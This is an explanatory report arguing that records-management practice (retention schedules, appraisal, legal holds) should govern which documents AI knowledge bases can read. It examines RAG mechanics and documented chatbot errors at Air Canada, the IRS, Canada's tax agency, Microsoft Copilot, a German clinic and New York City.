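# Records management as a basis for governing AI knowledge bases

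## What do records managers do, and what is an AI knowledge base?

Records management is the work of deciding which of an organisation's documents to keep, how long to keep them before destroying them, and how to show that they are genuine. Government departments, banks and hospitals employ specialists to do it, largely because a court, an auditor or a member of the public may later ask what the organisation did and why. An AI knowledge base is the set of documents that an AI system can search or read when it answers a question, as distinct from what its model learned in training. For example, a company might connect a chatbot to its staff handbook, its contracts and fifteen years of shared folders so that staff can ask it questions instead of searching for the file.

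Somebody has to decide which of those files the chatbot may use. Records managers have long made similar decisions about paper and later about email, and some lawyers, archivists and companies now argue that the same rules should apply to the files AI uses. To judge that argument, readers need to know something about what a record is and how a document ends up in an AI system's answer.

### What makes a document a record

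The main international standard for records management is ISO 15489, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first part, *Information and documentation* (2016), defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. "Evidence" here means documentation of a transaction, whether or not it is ever used in court. A record can be in any format, such as an email, a database row or a scanned receipt.

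When an employee claims back the price of a train ticket for a client visit, she fills in a form, attaches the receipt, and gets her manager's approval. The form, the receipt and the approval are records because together they show how much the company paid, to whom and why. The receipt alone would show only that someone bought a ticket. A sticky note reminding her to file the claim is not a record. ISO also counts metadata, the information about a record's context and handling, as part of the record.

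The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which oversees federal agencies' records, has a rule about copies that matters a good deal for AI. Under its *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025), a copy's status depends on what people use it for. An employee's personal copy of a procedure, kept for convenience, is not a record, but a copy that has a different function from the other copies is. NARA gives the example of a copy posted on an internal or external website to make the information available. A document that the agency ought to keep is a record even if nobody has filed it.

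### The four qualities

ISO names four characteristics that a record needs before anyone can treat it as authoritative evidence: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability.

A record is authentic if its keeper can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the person it names made or sent it at the stated time. It is reliable if people can trust its contents as a full and accurate account of the facts and depend on them in later work. ISO therefore wants someone with direct knowledge of the event, or a system that routinely handles such transactions, to make the record at the time or soon after.

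The US federal rules on electronic records, which follow the 2001 edition of the ISO standard, define integrity and usability. Under eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* (2009), the online text of those rules, integrity means that a record is complete and unaltered, and agencies must protect it with controls such as audit trails. A record is usable if people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret it. The Digital Curation Centre summarises the standard in nearly the same words.

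A record can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose the employee claims for a taxi ride she never took. The form is authentic, since she did submit it on that date, and nobody has tampered with it since, but it is unreliable. An AI system that reads the form will report the taxi ride as a fact. Correct information can also lack a known origin, as when someone pastes an accurate paragraph of company policy into an untitled document and a year later nobody can show where it came from.

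Authorities draw the boundaries between a record's qualities slightly differently. Archives New Zealand's *Key definitions* treats integrity as part of authenticity, so a corrupted record loses both. Diplomatics, the discipline of judging whether a document is genuine, studies the document's form, its makers and how it was passed down.

### The life of a record

NARA divides the life of a record into creation or receipt, maintenance and use, and disposition. Records managers use four tools to control how a record moves through these stages, and all four apply to the expense claim.

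Appraisal is deciding which records are worth keeping, for what purpose and for how long. In ISO's approach, as Archives New Zealand explains it, appraisal starts by asking what the organisation does, what could go wrong, and what records it therefore needs to create. NARA distinguishes the administrative, fiscal and legal value that a record has for the agency that made it. An expense claim has all three for a while, because the accounts office needs it to pay the employee, an auditor may check it, and lawyers would want it if the employee disputed the amount. NARA treats archival value, meaning lasting historical worth, separately and finds it in very few federal records.

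A retention schedule is an approved list that gives each class of records a retention period, an event that starts the period, and a final action. It covers classes, such as travel vouchers (an example NARA uses), because nobody could rule on every document one by one. For example, a company might keep expense claims for seven years from the end of the financial year in which it paid them, then destroy them, though the actual period depends on local law and the company's needs. If the company pays a claim in March 2026 and its financial year ends in December, the claim is due for destruction at the end of 2033.

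Disposition is that final action, usually destruction or transfer to an archive. ISO defines destruction as eliminating or deleting a record "beyond any possible reconstruction", so dragging a file to the recycle bin does not qualify. This strict definition matters once an AI system holds copies of a document.

A legal hold is an order or duty that suspends the destruction of records because they may be needed as evidence. If a tax authority opens an inquiry into the company's travel spending in the autumn of 2033, the company must keep the claim until the hold ends, even if its scheduled destruction date has passed. US federal rules require electronic recordkeeping systems to be able to apply such holds.

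### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The most common design for an AI knowledge base is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds relevant passages and a language model then answers from them. Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, analyzed the method in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), which is a good guide to what happens to a document in the process.

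Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text and cuts it into chunks, passages short enough to search one at a time. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can separate a rule from its exception or a paragraph from its heading. A more careful method uses a language model to cut where the subject changes. The authorities also advise removing headers, footers and page numbers because they clutter the text. This is sensible for search, but it should concern a records manager, because organisations often print the version number, the date and the word "superseded" in the header or footer. A chunk can easily keep a record's content but lose the metadata that made it a record.

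Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, so passages about similar things lie close together even if they share few words. A vector index stores the embeddings, along with the chunks or links back to them.

When an employee asks "How much can I spend on a hotel in Leeds?", the same embedding model turns her question into a list of numbers. The retriever, the search component, then looks for the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|), where *q* and *c* are the lists of numbers for the question and the chunk, treated as vectors. It approaches 1 as the two vectors come closer to pointing in the same direction. The system adds the best few chunks to her question and passes them to the language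 model, which writes the answer. Some systems also show which documents the chunks came from.

That formula measures closeness of meaning and does not account for dates, authorship or whether a rule is still in force. The 2019 travel policy and its 2026 replacement probably differ by a few figures in otherwise identical sentences, so their embeddings will be nearly the same and both will score well.

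The Datenschutzkonferenz notes two further weaknesses. Ideally, every fact in the answer comes from the documents and the model contributes only the language, but things the model learned in training can slip in. The retriever may also miss part of a chain of conditions spread across a long document. If the hotel limit appears on page 3 and the exemption for trade fairs on page 40, the exemption may lie too far from the question for the retriever to pick it up. Some systems try to fix this with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, which queries the retriever repeatedly.

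### Live search, agent memory and training

RAG in this form needs a prepared copy of the documents. Live search doesn't, at least on the AI side. The system queries the files where they are already stored and reads the results. NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* describes Microsoft's Copilot as using organisational data in network drives or in SharePoint, Microsoft's document platform. Other systems connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. The British government's digital service and the UK National Archives have piloted MCP to give AI live access to official data, according to Think Digital Partners' *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity* (2026).

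Live search helps avoid stale copies, because a correction to a file can reach the next answer. It can also draw on any other files people have left in the places it searches. A training course for North Dakota's state records staff, from the state's IT department, NDIT (2025), lists the places to clean up before generative AI arrives: desktops, download folders, shared drives, mailboxes, messaging apps and old USB sticks. Records managers have given little attention to most of these places.

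Some agents also have a memory, made up of notes they write in one session and read in the next. A note might summarise a conversation or record a user's preferences or a fact the agent looked up. The model composes these notes, so they are new text and may contain new errors. If an agent notes in January that the hotel limit is £140 and the company raises it in February, the agent will keep reading £140 from its note until someone or something corrects it.

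Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to fit the documents, as does fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts. Afterwards, nobody can locate a passage in the model and remove it, although attackers can sometimes extract pieces of the training text. RAG leaves the parameters unchanged and gathers its extra material anew for each question. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore considers personal data in a vector database simple to update, delete or disclose on request, compared with data that a model has learned. This is true of the database itself, but whether it is true of the whole system depends on how many other copies exist.

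| Way in | Where the text is when the system answers | Derived copies |
|---|---|---|
| RAG with a vector index | In a separate store, in pieces | Chunks, embeddings, cached answers, logs of questions and retrieved passages |
| Live search | In the original file | Passages in the session history, the search tool's own index, cached answers, logs |
| Agent memory | In notes from earlier sessions | Summaries, extracted facts, sometimes embeddings of these |
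| Training or fine-tuning | Dispersed through the model's parameters | Training files, cleaned or labelled versions of them, saved versions of the model |

A derived copy is anything that a person or system makes from a document for the AI system's use, or that the AI system itself makes from the document. All four routes end in another derived copy, the answer, which a user may paste into an email or report, where it exists independently of the AI system.

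NARA has begun to address whether such copies are themselves records. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), the test is again how the material is used. An AI output is probably a record if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business, but probably not if nobody acts on it. Copies of agency records that an agency uses to train AI are probably records too. NARA's general schedules do not yet cover bodies of training data, so an agency needs its own schedule before it may destroy them. NARA's lists do not include chunks and embeddings. Its older rule about copies seems to make them records, because an index that exists to answer staff questions has a purpose the original files lack, but this is an inference, and an agency could argue otherwise.

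### The case for letting records rules decide

The thesis is that records management should govern what AI systems can read. This differs from the more modest claim that organisations should manage what AI systems *produce* as records, which is the claim national archives have mostly addressed. National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* applies the same retention rules to a financial report written by AI as to one written by a person. NARA's memorandum likewise treats AI materials as possible records. NARA tells agencies to build records requirements into their AI policies, but states that the memorandum sets no policy on AI governance.

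Governing an AI knowledge base through records management also has to involve more than destroying documents on time. An organisation may need to keep its 2019 travel policy for years because it shows what the rule was when it paid the 2019 claims. During that time, an AI system with access to the policy can quote it as the current rule. For records management to help prevent this, the class, status and holds that records managers attach to a document must also determine whether the AI system may read it, and for which questions.

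According to the law firm Reed Smith, retention schedules get rid of outdated material before anyone feeds it to an AI tool, and they can flag data that needs extra review or should stay out of AI altogether. Records inventories, which map the schedule to actual storage locations, show which sources are fit for AI use and which systems to exclude. The firm expects this to reduce the risk that an AI tool takes in sensitive or legally privileged material, and to give regulators the documentation they ask for. In Reed Smith's podcast *From records retention to AI readiness* (October 2026), the partner Anthony Diana argues that an organisation cannot manage its data at all without a retention schedule. He and his colleague Therese Craparo criticise templates because a schedule is useful only if the business has worked out for itself which information matters.

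Records professionals make a similar case but put more emphasis on who should be in charge. RIMPA (2026), a professional body for records managers in Australia, holds that AI governance must include records governance. Wiegert (2025), in *AI, Archives, and the Future of Information Governance*, relays the message from a conference of American government archivists that records managers should help direct AI adoption, not just go along with it. For British archivists, the Archives and Records Association's *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* make careful preparation, documentation and governance a condition of using AI on a collection.

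Most of these advocates stand to gain if people believe them. Reed Smith advises clients on retention schedules. IQBG's *AI Can’t Use What It Can’t Find*, a company blog post for records leaders in US federal agencies, presents retention and content governance as the foundation of the whole AI strategy and promises those leaders "a stronger seat at the table" if they make the argument. The thesis may still be true, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

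The British pilot comes closest to testing how much good recordkeeping improves AI answers. According to the Government Digital Service, early results suggested that AI gave significantly better answers with live access to documents through MCP than from its training data alone. Because this compares having the documents with not having them, it leaves open how much good recordkeeping adds. The next phase is to examine how data maturity, meaning roughly how well an organisation keeps and describes its data, could reduce the risks of exposing government datasets to AI.

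In the revised foreword to the National Archives of Australia's *Building trust in the public record* (2021), the archive's director-general, Simon Froude, writes that as technologies like AI emerge, it has never been more important to safeguard accurate and trustworthy information, and that this depends on coordinated approaches to information management and the new technologies. The same policy reports the archive's surveys of government agencies, whose average score for information management rose only from 3.6 out of 5 in 2022 to 3.7 in 2024. Among the weakest areas were recording when agencies can destroy or transfer information, and destroying it. RIMPA argues that a delay in disposal may reflect a legal hold, a pending approval or a tight budget, and need not mean that an agency is incapable. That may well be right, but an AI system connected to the files can still read everything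 awaiting disposal.

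## What has gone wrong when AI systems answered from badly kept files?

Since 2022, courts, auditors and journalists have documented several chatbots and workplace assistants that gave wrong answers or read files their settings should have excluded. The best-documented cases involve an airline, a German beauty company, the tax agencies of the United States and Canada, New York City and Microsoft. In most of these cases, nobody has established that the files were at fault, although sellers of document software present such cases as proof that organisations need tidier files. In one case, both sides agreed in court that the files contained no false statement on the point at issue.

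The cause of an error matters because records management can only fix what is wrong with the records. An AI assistant could fail in several ways when an employee asks about the travel policy. It may quote the 2019 hotel limit because the old policy is still in the folder. It may show a trainee the directors' expense claims because someone once gave all staff access to them. It may draw on a claim that the company should have destroyed years ago. Or it may retrieve the current, properly filed policy and still state the wrong figure. Better control of the files could prevent the first three errors but would do little about the last.

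### Outdated and contradictory documents

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. The airline refused, and in February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

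In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

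The tribunal did not find that the chatbot's answer came from an outdated policy, though the case is now a stock example of a stale document. The founder of AODocs, which sells document management software, gives that explanation in TechRadar's *What is Version Drift in AI?* Rivers noted that Air Canada had given him no information about the nature of its chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. Moffatt's exchange took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a prewritten reply seems more likely than one that a language model made up. If so, the airline was publishing two contradictory texts about the same rule.

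A list of every place where the airline stated its bereavement rule, including the chatbot's replies, would have been more useful than clearing out old files. Staff could have used it to check each statement against one authoritative text. Clearing out old files might not have prevented the error, since the right policy was already on the website, one click away from the wrong one. The US National Archives' rule about copies supports keeping such a list, because it treats a copy that serves a new purpose as a record in its own right. But if a model did generate the reply, no such list would have included it, because the text did not exist until Moffatt asked.

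Poor evidence also hurt the airline's case. It relied on its tariff without supplying the relevant part, and it offered no figures for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's. Moffatt, by contrast, had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply.

A chatbot at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) provides a clearer case of neglected content. The IRS has run it since December 2021, mainly for people with unpaid tax or overdue returns. It gives preprogrammed responses, so no language model could have garbled them. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (TIGTA, 2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions where the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the taxpayer had typed. The auditors worried that bad answers could lead people to file inaccurate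 returns or contact the IRS again.

Some of the problems came from poor upkeep. TIGTA (2026) recommended that the IRS repair broken links and insufficient responses, and let users of the chatbot's Spanish version type keywords and questions, as users of the English version can. The IRS agreed and has started on the corrections, but TIGTA lists the recommendation as open. If every published answer had had a named owner and a review date, someone would probably have noticed a broken link. Review dates would have helped less with the questions that the chatbot could not recognise, because nobody had written the content for them.

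Canada's tax agency had a similar chatbot, called Charlie, on 13 of its web pages. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based and reports that the federal auditor general, Karen Hogan, found it right about a third of the time. The agency had spent C$18 million on it, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie'* (2025), a repost of a National Post story. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports that Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for Charlie's true accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%.

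The auditors tested the agency's human staff more thoroughly, placing 167 calls to its contact centres between February and May 2025. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, agents gave accurate answers to only 17% of general questions about individual taxes and just over half of those about business taxes and benefits. Accuracy counted for less than 9% of an agent's performance score. Inaccurate answers were therefore not limited to the chatbot, and for the staff the auditors mostly recommended training, feedback and incentives. Bad reference material may also have contributed, but other AI tools did better on the same questions, which suggests that correct answers were publicly available. In November 2025 the agency moved Charlie to generative AI and reported accuracy of about 90% in tests before release.

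### Files open to too many people

A workplace assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot normally searches with the permissions of the person who asks. If a manager saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder open to all staff, every employee could already have opened it, but few would have known to look. The assistant may reveal its contents in response to a vague question about pay.

Guidance on this risk is easier to find than reports of incidents. The English NHS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, for example, tells organisations to restrict personal data, such as human resources records, to the people who need it. This advice is sensible, but it does not show that an assistant has exposed anyone's file. A hospital or company that discovers such an exposure can usually fix the permissions without telling anyone outside, unless data protection law requires it to report.

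The best-documented incident with a workplace assistant was caused by a software fault rather than badly kept files. Microsoft's customers can put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on emails and documents, then set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. In January 2026 customers began to report that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails anyway, and Microsoft confirmed the fault in a service advisory of 3 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seemed unaffected. By 10 February a fix was on its way to customers.

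A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. By contrast, the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, refers to privacy breaches. Microsoft's account is more specific, and if it is right, no email reached a stranger through the fault itself. But the customers' rule that Copilot should leave these emails alone still failed. They had set it perhaps because they did not want confidential text in summaries that a user might paste elsewhere.

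This case is awkward for records management because the organisations had done what a records manager would ask. Someone had classified and labelled the emails, and a policy tied the label to what the AI could read, but the software ignored it. Labels and schedules need regular testing as well as careful drafting, and Office365ITPros shows how easy a test can be. It labelled a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about the project. The fault had been fixed by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An organisation could put such a message in each kind of folder and repeat the question every week. Office365ITPros also recommends hiding whole SharePoint sites from Copilot, but that would not have caught this fault because the emails were in Outlook.

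### Files past their destruction date

None of these cases was caused by a document that the organisation should have destroyed. This is more likely because the problem goes unnoticed than because these documents rarely do harm. An answer drawn from an expired file is often correct. If the assistant finds an applicant's medical details in a recruitment folder that the company should have emptied in 2019, the details may be accurate, and the person who asked has no reason to suspect a breach of the retention schedule. The applicant, who does have a reason to complain, never sees the answer.

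The Copilot fault comes closest to a public failure that destroying files would have prevented. Most abandoned drafts have little value as evidence, and a company that deleted them after, say, 90 days would have had fewer confidential drafts for Copilot to summarise. Sent Items are harder, because many sent emails record what an organisation told somebody, and the organisation must keep them for years. Deleting files could therefore have reduced the exposure but not ended it. For now, the case for destroying files before connecting an AI system to them rests more on data protection law and common sense than on public failures.

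### Wrong answers from correct sources

On 3 April 2025, a visitor to the website of Aesthetify, a German company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, asked its chatbot whether "Rick and Nick" were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company's two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot answered yes and, in reply to two further questions, called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither man has completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

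A consumer association took the company to the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled on 12 May 2026. The full judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, gives unusual detail about the knowledge base. The company claimed that its contractor had used only content from a vector database, such as the company's web pages and frequently asked questions. The association could not confirm that, but both sides agreed that this content included no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The directors' profiles on the website were also accurate. The judges concluded that a careful operator should have foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate, meaning generate a false statement that its sources do not support, when somebody asked this obvious question. They banned the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for violations,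 ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

This is the clearest documented case of a model going wrong with a correct source, though other text on the website may have contributed to the error. At some point the website had advertised that doctors on the staff, some of whom had since left, held specialist titles in plastic surgery and dermatology. A retriever looking for text close in meaning to the visitor's question could easily have returned those passages, and the model might then have attached the titles to the wrong doctors. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, removing the pages about former staff would have made the mistake a little less likely, though the titles of current staff would still have been there.

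Appraisal, a different records control, might have worked better, because in the ISO sense it also covers records that an organisation needs but has not yet made. A doctor's profile lists his qualifications and seldom mentions those he lacks, so the retriever had no passage that answered the question with a no. A sentence in the FAQ stating that neither director is a specialist would have supplied one. The company instead added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contains the German word for "specialist", and a filter that suppresses the word in replies. This works, but presumably it also stops the chatbot from saying which doctors on the staff are specialists.

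Sometimes an AI system's answer has no document behind it. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, which relies on reporting by Ars Technica, no such policy existed. Tidying the files would not have prevented this, but a register of policies in force might have, if the company had let the chatbot announce only policies it could cite from the register. Someone would still have to check the citations, because a model can cite a real document for something that is not in it.

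The errors of New York City's chatbot for business owners are harder to attribute to badly kept files. The city launched the chatbot in 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions about local rules. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* recalls two of their findings. The chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in New York. The city left the chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a recording in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said "That can't happen to government" while discussing Air Canada's trouble with its chatbot.

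The city moved to end the project only after a change of mayor. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among the spending he would cut, though his office did not yet have a date for taking it down. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, which covered the whole MyCity system, concluded that the city had managed both the project and its contracts poorly. By then the city had spent $100 million on the system, and the office in charge had asked for $81 million more.

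The journalists tested the chatbot from outside, so they could see its answers but not the passages it retrieved. The advice on tips could have come from a badly written city web page, a retriever that missed the relevant page, or a model that ignored it. The tests also cannot show whether any landlord or employer acted on the advice. But ordinary questions were enough to reveal the errors, so the city could have found them before launch without knowing their cause.

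### What surveys and anecdotes add

The one survey figure that bears directly on outdated documents comes from Slite, which sells software for company knowledge bases. For *The Hidden Dangers of Stale Documentation in 2026* (2026), Slite surveyed 143 people, a mix of engineers, operators and company founders, about the worst trouble that out-of-date documents had caused them. Over three quarters reported that an AI tool at their company had given a wrong answer based on an outdated document. The sample is hardly representative, since people with a bad story are more likely to respond. Respondents who know what the survey is about may also be quick to blame a document for an error the model made by itself. At face value, the figure means that more than a hundred people have seen the problem at least once. It doesn't show how often the problem happens, because that would require knowing how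 many questions the AI tools answered correctly.

A survey about overshared files would be even harder to trust, because an employee who has come across a colleague's salary through an assistant may well keep quiet about it.

Trade writers also tell stories that fit records management theory almost perfectly. In GenAI Systems Lab's *Case Study*, a financial firm's compliance team updates its trading restrictions policy in the content system, but nobody updates the chatbot's index. The chatbot answers from the old policy for three weeks, until someone makes a trade that breaks the new rules. The Content Wrangler's *AI Didn't Create Documentation Debt* relays a client's account of a tool that guides engineers through live security breaches, which read out-of-date product documents and gave instructions that made things worse.

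Neither story names the company, so outsiders cannot check it. The mechanisms are still plausible, and an index can fall out of sync in any system that keeps a prepared copy of its documents. Controlled experiments are better evidence than either story that models repeat outdated text. The stories are also very weak evidence of how often companies suffer real losses this way.

### Why so few failures come to light

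Many organisations do not collect the information that would reveal a failure. TIGTA found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its chat tools. The agency's statistics were so unreliable that one report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, when the system allows three. At the end of a chatbot session, the IRS asks taxpayers two survey questions and tells them that it is collecting their feedback. But according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collect nor review the responses.

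Hospitals have the same gap, and the stakes are higher. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) reports on an inspection of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public health system. The department's inspector general found that staff were using two chatbots to draft clinical notes and that its system for reporting patient safety problems had no category for AI. A nurse can still report a mistake in such a note, but nobody can count the reports that involve AI.

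Court cases are rare. In *The emerging common law of chatbots* (June 2026), the law firm DLA Piper compared the Hamm and Air Canada rulings and knew of no similar case that a US court had decided. Neither ruling comes from a country's highest court, and the sums were small. Moffatt pursued the claim for more than a year, which most people who lose a few hundred dollars to a chatbot's mistake will not do. Companies may also not know about their errors. In *A chatbot gone astray*, the German law firm Härting observes that operators will probably learn of a violation only from the faulty answer itself.

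Existing collections of incidents have their own bias. The OECD's monitor also contains an entry on research by Rubrik, a security vendor, about the risks of AI agents. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) explains that the article it covers reports no actual harm, so a simple count of the monitor's entries could include a vendor's forecast as an event. News of the Copilot fault, which affected paying customers, was slow to spread beyond them. Microsoft's advisory went to its customers, Office365ITPros wrote about it ten days later, and CPO Magazine dates wider public attention to a report by Bleeping Computer on 18 February, four weeks after the first complaints.

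Published cases therefore over-represent chatbots that answer customers, who can take screenshots, call a journalist or sue. Most of the AI systems that records managers worry about answer employees from internal files, and an employee who is given the wrong hotel limit will usually just dispute it with the accounts office. The real number of such failures is almost certainly higher than the published number, but nobody knows by how much, or whether bad files cause most of them.

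Even when a case reaches a court, evidence of what caused the error can be missing. To tell whether an outdated document or the model caused it, an investigator needs the passages the system retrieved and the version of the rule in force that day. The Canadian tribunal had a screenshot of the answer but no evidence of how the chatbot produced it. In Hamm, the company argued that nobody could determine whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the error.

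## How should an organisation choose which documents an AI system may read?

Appraisal is the judgement of which records are worth keeping, and archivists have argued for about a century over who should make it and by what standard. Choosing what an AI system may read is a similar decision, but it is much easier to reverse. When an archivist rejects a file, it is usually destroyed, whereas a company that leaves a file out of a knowledge base still has it and can add it later. A wrong exclusion therefore does less harm, so the company can be stricter than an archivist would be.

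### Letting the department decide

Hilary Jenkinson, of the Public Record Office in London, first published his *Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when the British government was struggling with the paperwork of the First World War. Tschan (2002) notes in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* that, by one estimate, the wartime records took up as much space as everything the office already held. Jenkinson still thought that archivists should avoid selecting records at all.

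Jenkinson's first reason was that a clerk who files a letter to get a job done isn't thinking about historians, so the file isn't shaped for them. He called this quality impartiality. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (2016) points out that the word doesn't mean that the contents are true or that the clerk was honest. An archivist who picks out the "important" papers for posterity adds his own judgement and so undermines this impartiality. Jenkinson's second reason was that records of the same activity explain one another, a link that later archivists named the archival bond. Removing half of a file can therefore change the meaning of the other half.

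Jenkinson let archivists weed out exact copies but left all other destruction to the office that had made the records, as long as it acted for its own business reasons and gave no thought to history. His "Golden Rule" was that an office should keep neither too much nor too little, with its papers so complete and well ordered that a successor could carry on the work with the least possible inconvenience if an accident wiped out the entire staff.

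Jenkinson was reluctant to have archivists select records, but, as Tschan explains, he expected the office to reduce its files and put them in order before archivists received them. His reluctance is therefore not an argument for connecting an AI system to everything. In a company, his approach would leave the choice to the department that does the work, with the Golden Rule as its test. The payroll team would admit the documents that a newcomer with no colleagues to ask would need to pay everyone correctly. A shared drive that nobody has cleared out for fifteen years would fail this test. The test suits a workplace assistant because many of the questions it receives come from newcomers.

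The archival bond is also a reason to admit or exclude whole files. Suppose an employee received a written warning in March and won her appeal in May. If the knowledge base contains the warning letter but not the appeal letter, the AI system will report a warning that no longer stands. Admitting both letters helps, although a retriever can still find a chunk of one and miss the other.

A department left to choose its own documents may never do so. *A Guide for Departmental Record Officers*, a British government manual, says that the government set up a committee under Sir James Grigg in 1952 after departments' own figures showed that arrangements for reviewing and storing old records were inadequate. Some archivists also objected to letting departments choose. The Canadian W. Kaye Lamb thought that administrators took too short a view of history to have the final word, and the American F.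 Gerald Ham complained that Jenkinson had dealt with the volume of modern records by ignoring it. A department can also leave out whatever embarrasses it, which would matter little for an assistant that explains the leave policy but a great deal for one that helps auditors.

### Judging value for other people

Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, faced even more paper and drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), he made selection the archivist's job. He distinguished a record's primary value, which is its usefulness to the agency that made it, from its secondary value, which is its usefulness to other people once the agency has finished with it.

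Schellenberg then divided secondary value into evidential and informational value. Evidential value depends on what a record shows about the organisation itself, such as how it was set up, what it decided and how it worked. Informational value depends on what the record shows about the people, places and events the organisation dealt with. A memo that creates a personnel department has evidential value. A ledger of every worker the department hired in the 1930s has mostly informational value, because a historian can use it to study migration or wages without being interested in the department. Many records have both kinds of value.

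The chapter *Informational Values* proposes three tests of informational value: uniqueness, form and importance. To judge uniqueness, the archivist checks whether the same information exists elsewhere in as complete and usable a form, and whether there are other copies of the record. To judge form, the archivist looks at how concentrated the information is and whether the records are legible and well arranged. Importance comes last because it is a matter of opinion, whereas an archivist can settle the other two by checking.

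Schellenberg's choice of documents for a knowledge base would depend on who asks the questions. An assistant that tells staff how much they can spend on a hotel uses records for their primary value, which his distinction between evidential and informational value doesn't cover. The distinction becomes useful when the users are lawyers, auditors or historians. They would want as evidence the old policies and the minutes explaining why the company changed them, and perhaps case files for the information they contain.

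Schellenberg's tests of uniqueness and form carry over more easily. A personnel department with nine copies of its leave policy can use uniqueness to limit the system to one copy and form to choose which one. Schellenberg describes how the National Archives kept a set of reports from agricultural agents, even though the State Department's files duplicated them, because the separate set was easier to use. For an AI system, a clean text file with its headings intact may likewise be a better choice than a scan of the signed original, as long as someone has checked that the words match.

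### Judging the work before the documents

By the 1970s archivists were criticising Schellenberg too. Ham warned that an archivist who follows research interests becomes a weathervane, turning with every fashion in historical research. Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, proposed what became known as macroappraisal. In Tschan's account, Cook held that people bring their own ideas of value to records, so the value doesn't lie in the records themselves. An archivist should therefore work out which functions, programmes and offices matter most, and how they affect society, before turning to the documents they produced.

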